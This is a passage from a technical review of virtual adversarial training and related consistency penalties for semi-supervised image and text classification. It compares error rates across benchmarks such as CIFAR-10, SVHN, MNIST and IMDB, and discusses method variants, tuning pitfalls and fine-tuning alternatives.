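A large gap in the experiments is that Miyato and colleagues gave no result for the same network trained only on the labelled images in these few-label tasks. The table therefore shows how much the adversarial direction improves on random noise, but not how much the unlabeled images help. They did report this baseline for fully labelled CIFAR-10, where the large network had an error of 6.67% with dropout alone, 6.30% with random perturbations and 5.81% with virtual adversarial ones. So the penalty also helps when labels are plentiful,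 and some of its benefit doesn't come from unlabeled data.

### What the ablations rule out

Extra rounds of power iteration did not lower the CIFAR-10 error, so a more accurate search for the leading eigenvector is unlikely to help. A better search of a different kind might still help, because extra rounds only refine the solution to the quadratic approximation, and that approximation may be poor at the large radius used for CIFAR-10.

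In 2015, Miyato and colleagues also found one round sufficient on two synthetic datasets, but both had only two classes, and with two classes a single round finds the leading eigenvector.

Smoothing the model's predictions over a larger radius improves accuracy only up to a point. Validation accuracy on SVHN and CIFAR-10 peaked at an intermediate radius and fell beyond it. Miyato and colleagues attribute the fall to over-regularisation, in which the model is needlessly trained to keep its predictions constant across perturbed images that no longer resemble natural ones.

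The previous section's test, which averaged nine random perturbations per update, suggests that random noise does worse mainly because it doesn't choose the worst direction, not because its gradients are less steady. However, that test used MNIST with all its labels, so it doesn't directly show that the same holds when labels are few.

The 2015 synthetic data are less informative on this point. Each of the two datasets had 16 training points in 100 dimensions, all labelled. Virtual adversarial training drew the intended boundary on both, while random perturbation did so on only one. But with two classes and 100 input dimensions, the average random penalty is about a hundredth of the adversarial one at the same radius and weight. Random perturbation would have needed ten times the radius to produce an equal penalty, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the perturbation's direction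 from that of the penalty's strength.

Adding shifted and flipped images to training with the penalty lowered the large network's CIFAR-10 error from 14.18% to 11.36%, and to 10.55% with entropy minimisation. This suggests that the penalty does not merely duplicate the effect of image augmentation. On SVHN, augmentation helped much less, lowering the error from 5.77% to 5.42%.

### Why entropy minimisation helps, and how it can harden mistakes

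A model can reduce the virtual adversarial loss by moving the decision boundary away from the unlabeled inputs, which is the aim, or by making its predictions flatter everywhere. The logistic model from the previous section shows the difference. Its weight vector has length 5, the radius is 0.2, and the example input has a logit of 1, which puts it fairly close to the boundary.

| Change to the model | Logit | Length of the weight vector | Virtual adversarial loss (quadratic estimate) | Entropy |
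| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 5 | 0.098 | 0.58 |
| Halve the weights and the constant | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.029 | 0.66 |
| Move the boundary away | 4 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.09 |

Flattening the model's predictions cuts the virtual adversarial loss by 70% but raises the entropy, while moving the decision boundary lowers both. The entropy term therefore discourages flattening, which is the unhelpful way to reduce the adversarial loss.

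The virtual adversarial penalty prevents a failure of entropy minimisation. Oliver and colleagues trained a small network on two interlocking crescents of points, with only a few labelled. With entropy minimisation alone, the network was extremely confident at every point after 1,000 steps, but it could become this confident just by scaling up its logits. Its decision boundary still cut through the crescents and wiggled around individual points. Virtual adversarial training found the correct boundary on the same data.

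Neither penalty uses labels, though, so both can reinforce wrong predictions. In the two-class model, the entropy penalty pushes a logit z further from zero with a force of |z|·p(1 − p), whatever its sign. Suppose an unlabeled input belongs to class 1 but has a logit of −1 early in training, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.27. The entropy penalty pushes the logit further down with a force of 0.20, and the virtual adversarial penalty pulls predictions for nearby inputs towards the wrong prediction. If the input had a label, the labelled loss would push the logit up with a force of 0.73. Without one, the correction has to come from other, labelled inputs through shared parameters, and when labels are few, there may be none in the same cluster.

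This mechanism follows from the objective. The experiments above showed that the combination lowered average error, but they did not measure how often the mechanism does damage. The original paper gave the entropy and virtual adversarial losses a weight of 1 each, while Oliver and colleagues used 0.06 for entropy and at most 0.3 for the virtual adversarial loss. They also raised the virtual adversarial weight gradually over the first 200,000 of 500,000 updates, which probably gives the labelled loss time to place the boundary before the penalty fixes it there.

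### The comparison with equal tuning

By 2018, papers on semi-supervised learning were hard to compare because researchers used different networks and put different amounts of effort into their baselines. Two papers using supposedly the same model reported baselines, trained only on labelled data, that differed by up to 15 points. Oliver and colleagues reimplemented the main methods on one standard network, a 28-layer Wide ResNet about half the size of the network in most earlier work. They gave each method and the labelled-only baseline 1,000 trials of automated hyperparameter search. They then simplified the settings by hand so that the methods differed in little beyond the learning rate, the penalty weight and method-specific settings.

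| Method | CIFAR-10 error, 4,000 labels (%) | SVHN error, 1,000 labels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled images only | 20.26 | 12.83 |
| Pseudo-labels | 17.78 | 7.62 |
| Π-model | 16.37 | 7.19 |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87 | 5.65 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 13.86 | 5.63 |
| Virtual adversarial training plus entropy minimisation | 13.13 | 5.35 |

Mean Teacher is a variant of the Π-model that takes its targets from a running average of the model's past parameters.

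This comparison includes the labelled-only baseline missing from the 2017 paper. Virtual adversarial training made about a third fewer errors than that baseline on CIFAR-10 and less than half as many on SVHN. It clearly led on CIFAR-10 but tied with Mean Teacher on SVHN. Entropy minimisation helped less than in the original experiments. On SVHN it lowered the error by 0.3 points, down from 1.5, which is not much more than the spread between runs.

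Careful tuning of the baseline also shrank the apparent benefit of unlabeled data. An earlier paper on the Π-model had reported that error on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.85% to 12.36%, whereas Oliver and colleagues found that it fell from 20.26% to 16.37%. A larger, heavily regularized network reached 13.4% using only the 4,000 labeled images. The networks differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of methods, but it shows that the choice of network can matter as much as the penalty.

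Oliver and colleagues raise a further doubt about their own experiments and almost everyone else's. They tuned on 5,000 labelled validation images for CIFAR-10 and more than 7,000 for SVHN, in both cases more than the model had for training. Anyone who really had those labels would train on them. To see how many validation images n are needed for a measured error to fall within p of the true error, they used Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees this with a probability of at least

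$$
1 - 2\exp(-2np^2).
$$

For 95% confidence and p = 0.01, n has to be about 18,400. The bound is pessimistic for a model that is usually right, so they also took ten small validation samples from SVHN and measured the trained models' errors on each. With about 100 images per sample, a tenth the size of the labelled training set, they could not tell the methods apart. Comparing methods only within the same sample didn't solve the problem.

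Virtual adversarial training has few settings to tune, which helps when labels are few, but a user can't safely copy the radius from another task. Oliver and colleagues needed 6.0 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on SVHN, probably because they normalised the two datasets differently. A user with a hundred labels to spare for tuning could easily pick a poor value.

### Against current methods

Newer methods have surpassed these CIFAR-10 results. A comparison in *SemiOccam* (2025) lists error rates for FlexMatch, a 2021 method, of 4.19% with 4,000 labels and 4.97% with only 40. The 40-label error rate is less than half of what virtual adversarial training achieved in 2017 and 2018 with 100 times as many labels. FlexMatch and its relatives FixMatch and UDA keep only confident predictions and train the model to make the same predictions on strongly altered copies of an image.

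Researchers still include virtual adversarial training in benchmarks, usually as an older baseline. *USB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) set up the test protocol that many later papers follow, with 14 methods on 15 tasks in images, text and audio. Its image tests started from a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network, already trained on other pictures. *USE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same framework to study irrelevant unlabeled data, and its runs without such data allow a direct comparison. Both papers tested CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with two labeled images per class.

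| Method | Error in the 2022 benchmark (%) | Error in the 2026 benchmark (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled images only | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 31.6 | 30.0 and 30.2 (two runs) |
| FixMatch | 30.5 | 32.5 |
| UDA | 30.8 | 28.7 |
| FlexMatch | 27.1 | 29.2 |

The method is still useful here and about as accurate as FixMatch, though which of the two does better depends on the benchmark. But the best methods are much more accurate. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports an error of 20.4% on CIFAR-100 with the same number of labels, although differences in setup may account for part of the gap.

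With 1,000 labels, Chen and colleagues found no benefit from virtual adversarial training. Its accuracy was 78.8% and 79.8% in two runs, compared with 80.1% for training on labelled images only. This result is hard to trust because accuracy rose to about 84% when they added irrelevant images to the unlabeled set. FixMatch, FlexMatch and UDA also improved unexpectedly, which suggests a problem with the runs on clean data.

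The method's results are erratic across a wider range of tasks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it ranked 12th of 14 on images, and it did worse than labelled-only training in one of nine image settings, three of ten text settings and four of nine audio settings. It had the lowest error on recognising spoken keywords with 50 labels, at 2.2%, compared with 6.8% for labelled-only training. On classifying music by genre, it raised the error from 52% to 80% with 100 labels, but by only four percentage points with 400. This pattern could arise if training reinforced the model's early mistakes or if the radius was badly chosen.

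Smaller comparisons are just as mixed. *SuperCM* (2025) still uses virtual adversarial training as one of its base methods. In its tests, virtual adversarial training beat the Π-model by ten points on CIFAR-10 at the lower of two label counts but did slightly worse than it on STL-10, another set of photographs. Virtual adversarial training reached 72.5% accuracy on one small two-class task in *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026), against 79.3% for the paper's proposed method.

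### Against fine-tuning a pretrained model

A simpler alternative is to train a model on other data and fine-tune it on the few labels, ignoring the unlabeled set. In 2018, Oliver and colleagues trained their standard network on ImageNet, a large labelled photograph collection, and fine-tuned it on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. The error was 12.09%, below the 13.13% of their best semi-supervised result. Removing the ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10 classes raised the error to 12.91%. The approach gave no convincing results on SVHN, so its success depends on how closely the two datasets are related.

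Pretrained models have since become much stronger. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, report 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training only a linear classifier on top of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model. For a harder test, they chose six datasets on which such models struggle, including satellite images, eye scans and counting tasks. They compared fine-tuning on labelled data alone with FixMatch, FlexMatch and two newer semi-supervised methods.

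With the pretrained model DINOv2, fine-tuned by training only a small set of added weights, labelled-only training averaged 56.0%, while the four semi-supervised methods averaged between 47.6% and 50.2%. With CLIP, another pretrained model, labelled-only training averaged 55.7%, and two of the four methods did better, the best at 59.7%. The comparison did not include virtual adversarial training, so its performance here has to be inferred from the results of methods that usually beat it.

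Virtual adversarial training can also help when training starts from a pretrained model. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, Wang and colleagues found that it barely converged when they trained a network from scratch, probably because four labels per class were too few to form correct clusters. When they started from a pretrained network, virtual adversarial training had an error of 21.3%, compared with 26.1% for training on the labelled images alone.

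Zhang and colleagues gained more from the unlabeled images with another method. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on the labeled images, chose a pseudo-label for each unlabeled image by a vote among the models, and trained a final model on these pseudo-labels. This raised the average accuracy to about 61%. Pseudo-labels from a single fine-tuned model brought little or no gain on average, so much of the improvement seems to come from combining models that make different mistakes.

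## Other consistency penalties and the perturbations they use

Virtual adversarial training adds a vector to the pixel values, searches for the vector that most alters the prediction, and uses the model's current prediction as the target. Other consistency penalties change at least one of these three choices. They all fit one template:

$$
\Omega(\theta;u) \;=\; D\big(q_u,\; p_\theta(\cdot|T_\varphi(u))\big).
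$$

T is the kind of change, φ its settings, q_u the target that the prediction has to match, and D a measure of the difference between two predictions. T determines which kind of change the model becomes stable under. If the method draws φ at random, the model becomes stable on average over such changes. If it searches for the worst φ, the model becomes stable even under the worst change the search can find.

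| Method | What it changes | How it picks the change | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Π-model | Image and dropout | At random | Prediction on a second random pass |
| Mean Teacher | Image and dropout | At random | Prediction of a model with averaged parameters |
| UDA | Image or text, strongly | At random | Prediction on the original |
| FixMatch | Image, strongly | At random | Most probable class on a mildly altered copy, if confident |
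| Virtual adversarial training | Pixel values | Search | Prediction on the original |
| Adversarial transformations | Position, shape or colour | Search | Prediction on the original |
| Tangent-normal regularisation | Pixel values, along and across the data manifold | Two searches | Prediction on the original |
| Virtual adversarial dropout | Units inside the network | Search near a random mask | Prediction under the random mask |
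| Virtual adversarial ladder networks | Pixel values and hidden layers | Search plus random noise | Prediction, or noiseless hidden values |
| Virtual adversarial training for text | Word embeddings | Search | Prediction on the original |

### Random changes and steadier targets

The Π-model, from *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2016), runs each image through the network twice, with different random shifts and dropout, and penalises the squared difference between the two outputs. The penalty's weight w(t) starts near zero, so the labelled images dominate early training, when the predictions are still unreliable.

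A single pass with dropout gives a noisy target. The same paper's second method, temporal ensembling, therefore stores a running average Z of the predictions on each image. *A Review on Semi-Supervised Relation Extraction* (2021) gives the update after each epoch, one pass through the training data, as

$$
Z \leftarrow \alpha Z + (1-\alpha)z,
$$

where z is the latest prediction and α is between 0 and 1. The average replaces the second pass, which makes training faster. However, each target changes only once per epoch, and on a large dataset an epoch can take a long time.

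*Mean teachers are better role models* (2017) instead averages the parameters, θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ, after every training step. The model with parameters θ′, called the "teacher", supplies the targets. This works on large datasets and on streaming data. With α = 0.95, θ′ is roughly an average of the parameters over the last 20 steps.

Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, repeated the comparison by Oliver and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, virtual adversarial training again did better than Mean Teacher, which did slightly better than the Π-model. On SVHN, where the first two had tied before, virtual adversarial training had an error of 5.3% and Mean Teacher 6.5%, but virtual adversarial training also had an entropy term, which the other two methods lacked.

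Both penalties train the model to give the same answer under typical shifts and dropout, and a steadier target doesn't change which perturbations it becomes robust to. *Mean teachers are better role models* treats the teacher and the adversarial search as two ways to reach the same goal and suggests combining them. The combination would keep the better target and replace the random perturbation with an adversarial one.

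### Strong augmentation with confident pseudo-labels

Augmentation had long been a modest aid to supervised training, because people applied it only to labelled sets, which are usually small. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019), or UDA, extends it to the unlabeled set. UDA draws an altered copy û of each unlabeled input and penalises

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot|u)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|\hat u)\big).
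$$

This is the virtual adversarial loss with a random, realistic alteration in place of the worst-case vector. Any alteration that is likely to preserve the label will do, including rewording a sentence. For tasks that label every word in a sentence, *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) averages the divergence over the words.

*FixMatch* (2020) combines this idea with pseudo-labels. It makes a weakly altered copy a(u) of each image, for example by a flip and a small shift, and a strongly altered copy A(u), for example with heavy distortion and colour changes. The weak copy supplies the label and the strong copy is the one to classify. Let q be the prediction on the weak copy and ŷ its most probable class. The penalty for one image is

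$$
\Omega(\theta;u) \;=\; \mathbf{1}\big[\max_y q(y)\ge\tau\big]\cdot\big(-\log p_\theta(\hat y\,|\,A(u))\big),\qquad q=p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot|a(u)).
$$

The bracket equals 1 if the highest probability reaches the threshold τ, commonly 0.95, and 0 otherwise. If the model gives "cat" 0.97 on the weak copy and 0.60 on the strong one, the penalty is −log 0.60, or 0.51. If it gives "cat" only 0.90 on the weak copy, the image adds nothing to the penalty at that step. *DoubleMatch* (2022), which extends FixMatch, traces the confidence rule to UDA and describes the strong augmentations as crucial to the gain over earlier methods.

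Training on the pseudo-label also minimises entropy. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 for both copies, a KL penalty is zero, but FixMatch's penalty is still 0.03 and pushes the probability towards 1.

FixMatch and virtual adversarial training concentrate on different inputs. In the two-class logistic model from earlier sections, a threshold of 0.95 excludes every input whose logit lies between −2.94 and 2.94, which are the inputs near the boundary, where the virtual adversarial loss is largest. FixMatch can still move the boundary, because a strong alteration may carry a confidently classified input across it. But it doesn't train on an uncertain image until the model becomes confident about it, and if the model is confidently wrong, the penalty reinforces the error. Carlini's poisoning attack, described in a later section, exploits this.

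A model that is stable under crops and colour changes can still be sensitive to a worst-case perturbation. Suppose the augmentations are affine transformations (shifts, rotations, scalings and shears), which have six parameters, and a separate brightness factor for each of the three colour channels. Small changes to these nine numbers can move an image in at most nine independent directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a model could be perfectly stable in all nine directions and as sensitive as before in the other 3,063, any of which an attacker who can alter every pixel value can use.

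Conversely, a small ball around an image does not contain even mild crops of it. For example, if a one-pixel-wide white vertical line spans the height of a black 32×32 RGB image, moving it one pixel sideways changes 192 values by 1 on a 0-to-1 scale, an L2 distance of 13.9. A perturbation within an L∞ radius of 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 1.74. A model that is robust to every attack within that radius may still change its prediction when the line moves.

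### Searching for the worst transformation

Suzuki and Sato keep the adversarial search but apply it to transformations. They object that virtual adversarial training smooths predictions only within a ball around each input. A small ball doesn't connect two images of the same class that are far apart, while a large one may extend into another class, where the prediction should change.

Their penalty replaces the added vector with a transformation f_φ that should leave the class unchanged, and searches over its settings:

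$$
\varphi_{\mathrm{adv}} \;=\; \arg\max_{\|\varphi-\varphi_{\mathrm{id}}\|\le\varepsilon}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|u)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|f_\varphi(u))\big).
$$

Here φ_id is the setting that leaves the image unchanged. The gradient with respect to φ is zero there, as it was for r, and a single round of power iteration works again, now on the curvature with respect to φ. The transformation only has to be differentiable with respect to φ. With f_φ(u) = u + φ and the L2 norm, the method reduces to virtual adversarial training.

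Suzuki and Sato's main version combines an affine transformation with added noise and runs the search over both. They also tested a control with the same transformations and radii but random settings. Every method in the table except the labelled-only baseline includes the entropy term, and each figure is an average of five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error, 4,000 labels (%) | SVHN error, 1,000 labels (%) |
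| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled images only | 20.35 | 12.33 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 13.68 | 5.32 |
| Random transformation | 12.71 | 6.06 |
| Adversarial transformation | 11.70 | 3.10 |

On CIFAR-10, about half of the improvement over virtual adversarial training comes from using transformations instead of noise, since even random transformations did better than adversarial noise. The other half comes from searching for adversarial transformations, though this is less certain because results with random transformations varied by 0.8 points between runs. On SVHN, random transformations did worse than virtual adversarial training, and the search halved their error. The comparison somewhat favours the search because the random transformations used radii chosen for the adversarial ones. The earlier calculation for ten classes suggests that random noise at such a radius has almost no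 effect.

The choice of transformation mattered as much as the search. Each version below also includes adversarial noise.

| Added transformation | CIFAR-10 error (%) | SVHN error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affine | 11.70 | 3.10 |
| Smooth warp with 16 control points | 13.06 | 4.12 |
| Separate shift for every pixel | 14.27 | 4.93 |
| Separate weight for each colour channel | 14.33 | 5.19 |

On CIFAR-10, shifting pixels separately and changing colour weights both did worse than virtual adversarial training alone. Suzuki and Sato suggest that shifting every pixel separately can break up an object's structure, while an affine transformation keeps straight lines straight. They attribute the colour-weight result to the preprocessing, after which scaling a channel no longer corresponds to a natural change of colour. An adversarial search makes a poor choice of transformation more harmful because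 it selects the settings that change the prediction, and these may also change the image's class.

The advantage was largest with few labels. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, the adversarial transformation had an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 50.2% for the best of the older methods that Suzuki and Sato tested.

They also improved the original penalty with little extra computation. The search always returns a perturbation of length ε, so training compares each input only with points on the surface of the ball of radius ε around it. They raised ε gradually from zero over 400,000 steps so that the penalty would also cover the interior. On CIFAR-10, virtual adversarial training had an error of 14.3% with ε = 10 from the start and 13.3% when ε was raised gradually to 10. The gradual increase was also slightly better than a constant ε of 6, which gave 13.7%.

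All these errors were measured on unaltered test images. The training should make the model more stable under the worst small rotation or shift, but Suzuki and Sato did not attack the trained models with transformations or noise.

### Separate penalties along and across the data manifold

Choosing transformations by hand requires knowing which changes preserve the class. In *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018) try to learn these changes from the unlabeled data. They assume that natural images lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. Moving along the surface turns one plausible image into another, while moving off it adds noise.

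They criticise virtual adversarial training for penalising all directions with one radius, when the semi-supervised assumption is only that labels vary smoothly along the manifold. In support, they report that for most of 500 CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class was about as close as the nearest image of the same class, or closer. This confirms that pixel distance is a poor guide to class. It doesn't show that the ball used in training contains images of other classes, because that depends on how the radius compares with those distances.

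To find directions along the manifold, Yu and colleagues first train a generative model on the images, such as a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short code z and a decoder g that turns the code back into an image. In their experiments on clothing pictures the code has 128 numbers. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to the code. A small change η to the code changes the image by about Jη, so the vectors of this form make up the tangent space, the flat approximation to the manifold at that image. The worst tangent perturbation solves

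$$
\max_{\eta}\;\tfrac12\,\eta^{\top}J^{\top}HJ\,\eta\qquad\text{with}\qquad \eta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\eta\le\varepsilon_1^2,
$$

where H is the same Hessian as before. Power iteration still works, but each round must also undo the stretching by JᵀJ, which takes several steps of an iterative solver for linear equations.

The second penalty is meant to cover perturbations perpendicular to the tangent space, with its own radius ε₂. Requiring r to be perpendicular to all 128 tangent directions was too awkward to compute, so Yu and colleagues require it to be perpendicular only to the tangent perturbation they have already found, and they enforce even this through a penalty rather than exactly. The "normal" perturbation may therefore still lie largely along the manifold, in one of the other 127 directions. In their pictures it looks like noise spread over the whole image, while the tangent perturbation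 follows the edges of objects.

The clearest comparison uses FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The table gives test error (%) with a variational autoencoder as the generative model.

| Penalty | 100 labels | 200 labels | 1,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual adversarial training | 27.69 | 20.85 | 14.51 |
| Tangent only | 26.45 | 20.53 | 14.02 |
| Normal only | 27.83 | 24.81 | 15.44 |
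| Both | 23.35 | 17.23 | 12.86 |

The tangent penalty alone was only slightly better than virtual adversarial training, which suggests that confining the search to the manifold isn't enough. Most of the gain came from combining both penalties, with a separate radius for each. Yu and colleagues tuned the radii on just 100 validation images, so the exact settings are noisy, but the combination performed best at all three label counts and also with a different generative model.

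On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and no augmentation, the full method had an error of 12.1%, compared with the 13.2% that Yu and colleagues quote for virtual adversarial training, though the two results used different preprocessing. The error rose to 13.9% with the tangent penalty alone and 15.9% with the normal penalty alone. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the normal penalty mattered more. The error was 3.8% with the full method, 4.1% with the normal penalty alone and 5.6% with the tangent penalty alone.

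Tangent-normal regularisation depends on the quality of the manifold it uses. In a toy dataset, the classes lie on two concentric rings with radii of 0.9 and 1.1, with 3,000 noisy unlabeled points and three labels per ring. Virtual adversarial training had an error of 23.8%. Tangent-normal regularisation had an error of zero with the true rings as the manifold and 12.5% with a rough manifold from an autoencoder.

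In principle, the tangent penalty protects against natural variation and the normal penalty against pixel noise. These two kinds of robustness motivate the method, but Yu and colleagues measured only clean error.

### Perturbing the inside of the network

Park, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*, leave the input alone and look for the most harmful set of hidden units to switch off. The starting point is the Π-model, which compares two random dropout masks. Their version keeps one random mask m_s and searches for the other:

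$$
m_{\mathrm{adv}}=\arg\max_{m}\;D\big(f_\theta(x,m_s),\,f_\theta(x,m)\big)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \tfrac1H\|m_s-m\|\le\delta .
$$

Here f_θ(x, m) is the prediction under mask m, and H is the number of units in the layer. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* explains that the limit δ stops the search from disconnecting a whole layer, which would block the training signal. It also describes a later version for image networks that switches off whole channels instead of single units.

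The gradient vanishes in this search too, because the divergence is zero at m = m_s. Park and colleagues instead take the gradient at the mask that keeps every unit, where the prediction generally differs from the one under m_s, so they do not need curvature. The sign of this gradient for each unit indicates whether keeping or dropping that unit should raise the divergence. The search starts from m_s and flips units in order of their expected effect until it reaches the limit.

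On MNIST with 1,000 labels, the error averaged over eight runs was 2.99% with ordinary dropout, 1.35% with virtual adversarial training, 1.00% with the Π-model and 0.99% with adversarial dropout. Searching for adversarial masks gave no measurable improvement over random masks on this easy task. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, adversarial dropout alone had an error of 11.3%, and adding the virtual adversarial penalty lowered it to 9.2%. A gain of this size suggests that the two penalties have different effects.

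Adversarial dropout makes the prediction less dependent on any small group of units. Someone attacking a trained model can change the input but can't switch off units, so the penalty doesn't simulate a test-time attack, and any protection against one would be a side effect.

*Virtual Adversarial Ladder Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Shinoda, Worrall and Brostow, 2017) combines virtual adversarial training with a ladder network, so that both the input and the hidden layers are perturbed. A ladder network adds random Gaussian noise to every layer of a classifier and trains a decoder to recover each layer's noiseless values, which requires no labels. The noise has the same strength in all directions, whereas virtual adversarial training perturbs only the input, in the direction that most changes the prediction. The paper tests four ways to combine them. Two add a virtual adversarial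 cost to the ladder's training objective, and two add virtual adversarial perturbations to the noise that the decoder has to remove. In each pair, one design applies the adversarial perturbations only to the image and the other applies them to every layer.

For the layer-wise version of the added cost, with z⁽ˡ⁾ for the noisy values in layer l, the extra term is

$$
\sum_l \alpha^{(l)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot|z^{(l)})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|z^{(l)}+r^{(l)}_{\mathrm{vadv}})\Big),
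$$

with a separate weight and radius for each layer. The table gives average MNIST errors in per cent, over ten runs for 50 labels and five runs for the rest.

| Model | 50 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual adversarial training | 5.38 | 2.14 | 1.11 |
| Ladder network | 1.86 | 1.45 | 1.10 |
| Added cost, image only | 2.42 | 1.65 | 1.28 |
| Added cost, every layer | 4.08 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
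| Adversarial noise, image only | 1.52 | 1.30 | 1.48 |
| Adversarial noise, every layer | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.51 |

Adding adversarial noise worked better than adding a penalty to the loss when labels were scarce, and it needed fewer passes through the network. It also made the results steadier. With 50 labels, the error of the best design varied by about 0.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the plain ladder network and 2.9 for virtual adversarial training. With 1,000 labels, the same noise made the results worse. Shinoda and colleagues infer that the extra regularisation helps only on sufficiently hard tasks. They tuned the settings only roughly, and MNIST is too easy to show whether the benefit carries over to photographs.

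They also measured how smooth the finished models were with respect to the image. For both the cost and the noise designs, perturbing only the image gave smoother predictions than perturbing every layer. So making the hidden layers smoother seems to make the model less smooth at the input, where an attacker acts. The attack results, covered in a later section, depend strongly on the norm.

### Text: perturbing embeddings instead of words

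Words pose a problem for all the gradient-based searches above. A text classifier typically receives each word as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position for that word and 0 everywhere else. Adding 0.01 to some of the entries gives a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. The smallest real change replaces a whole word, which may reverse the meaning of the sentence.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, moved the perturbation one step further into the model. The first layer of the network looks up an embedding for each word, a vector of a few hundred learned numbers, and these can change by any amount. But the model also learns the embeddings, so it could defeat the penalty by making them very long, after which a perturbation of fixed length would hardly matter. To prevent this, they normalise the embedding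 v_k of each word k:

$$
\bar v_k=\frac{v_k-\mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}},\qquad \mathrm{E}(v)=\sum_j f_j v_j,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(v)=\sum_j f_j\,(v_j-\mathrm{E}(v))^2,
$$

where f_j is the frequency of word j in the training text and the operations apply to each entry separately. Joining the normalised embeddings of a document into one long vector gives an input on which the usual search works, again with one round of power iteration.

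The radius applies to the whole document, so the change to each word is small. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, a radius of 5 worked very well. The average review has 239 words, and each word's embedding has 256 entries with a variance of 1, so its typical length is 16. If the perturbation were spread evenly, it would move each embedding by 0.32, or 2% of that length.

The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word. The researchers first trained it to predict the next word on both labeled and unlabeled text. IMDB has 25,000 labeled training reviews and 50,000 unlabeled ones, so labels were not scarce.

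| Training on IMDB | Test error (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining and dropout only | 7.39 |
| Random perturbation, labelled reviews | 7.20 |
| Random perturbation, all reviews | 6.78 |
| Adversarial training, labelled reviews | 6.21 |
| Virtual adversarial training, all reviews | 5.91 |

Randomly perturbing all reviews lowered the error by 0.6 points, and choosing the direction adversarially lowered it by another 0.9. The image experiments showed the same pattern. The gains from virtual adversarial training were smaller on other datasets, where it cut the error from 6.2% to 5.5% on product reviews and from 7.4% to 7.1% on news articles with 55 topics.

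Virtual adversarial training raised the error on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short snippets from film reviews, from 17.9% to 19.1%. Adversarial training on the labeled snippets lowered it to 16.8%, and the two penalties together gave 16.6%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the unlabeled loss overwhelmed the labeled one because the labeled snippets were few and very short. Another possible cause is that the nearly eight million unlabeled texts came from a different source, Amazon reviews. The increase amounts to about 13 of the 1,066 test snippets, though it is an average over five random splits.

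The penalty also changed the embeddings. After ordinary training, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", because the two words appear in similar sentences and pretraining groups words by grammatical role. After virtual adversarial training, "bad" ranked 21st. If the two words were close, a small perturbation could turn a positive review into a negative one, so the penalty favours embeddings that keep them apart.

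Miyato and colleagues state that this training is not a defence. It makes the model stable under small changes to word embeddings, but a perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no word, and an attacker who submits text cannot change the embeddings directly. The attacker might instead replace a word with a synonym or misspell it, and the new word's embedding may lie far outside the perturbation radius.

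*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) narrows this gap by combining directions from a word towards other words in the vocabulary to build the perturbation. A reader can then see which replacement the perturbation points to, although the perturbed vector still generally doesn't match a real word's embedding. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) keeps the original embedding perturbations as part of a larger training objective.

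*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) later applied the penalty to fine-tuning large pretrained language models. It added to the loss the largest divergence that a small change in the embeddings can cause, summing the KL divergence in both directions. Its purpose is to keep a very large model from overfitting the labelled examples of the new task, and it uses only those examples, with no unlabeled text.

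Unlike augmentation, perturbing a vector of numbers doesn't require knowing what a harmless change looks like. *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (Moore, Shim and colleagues, 2025) left FixMatch and its relatives out of its comparisons because those methods are made for images. A table of medical measurements can't be cropped or flipped, but a search can still find the small change to its entries that most alters the prediction. The 2026 radio-signal classifier mentioned earlier also uses this search outside images and text. The difficulty on such data is choosing the norm that measures the size of a change. A single radius for blood pressure and age makes sense only after someone has decided how many units of blood pressure are equivalent to a year of age.

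## Training on attacked unlabeled inputs to resist attacks at test time

In 2019, several groups adapted the perturbation search used in virtual adversarial training to make classifiers resist attacks, and found that unlabeled images could provide most of the benefit of labeled ones. This is possible because of how a classifier's errors under attack can be divided.

### Which errors under attack involve the label

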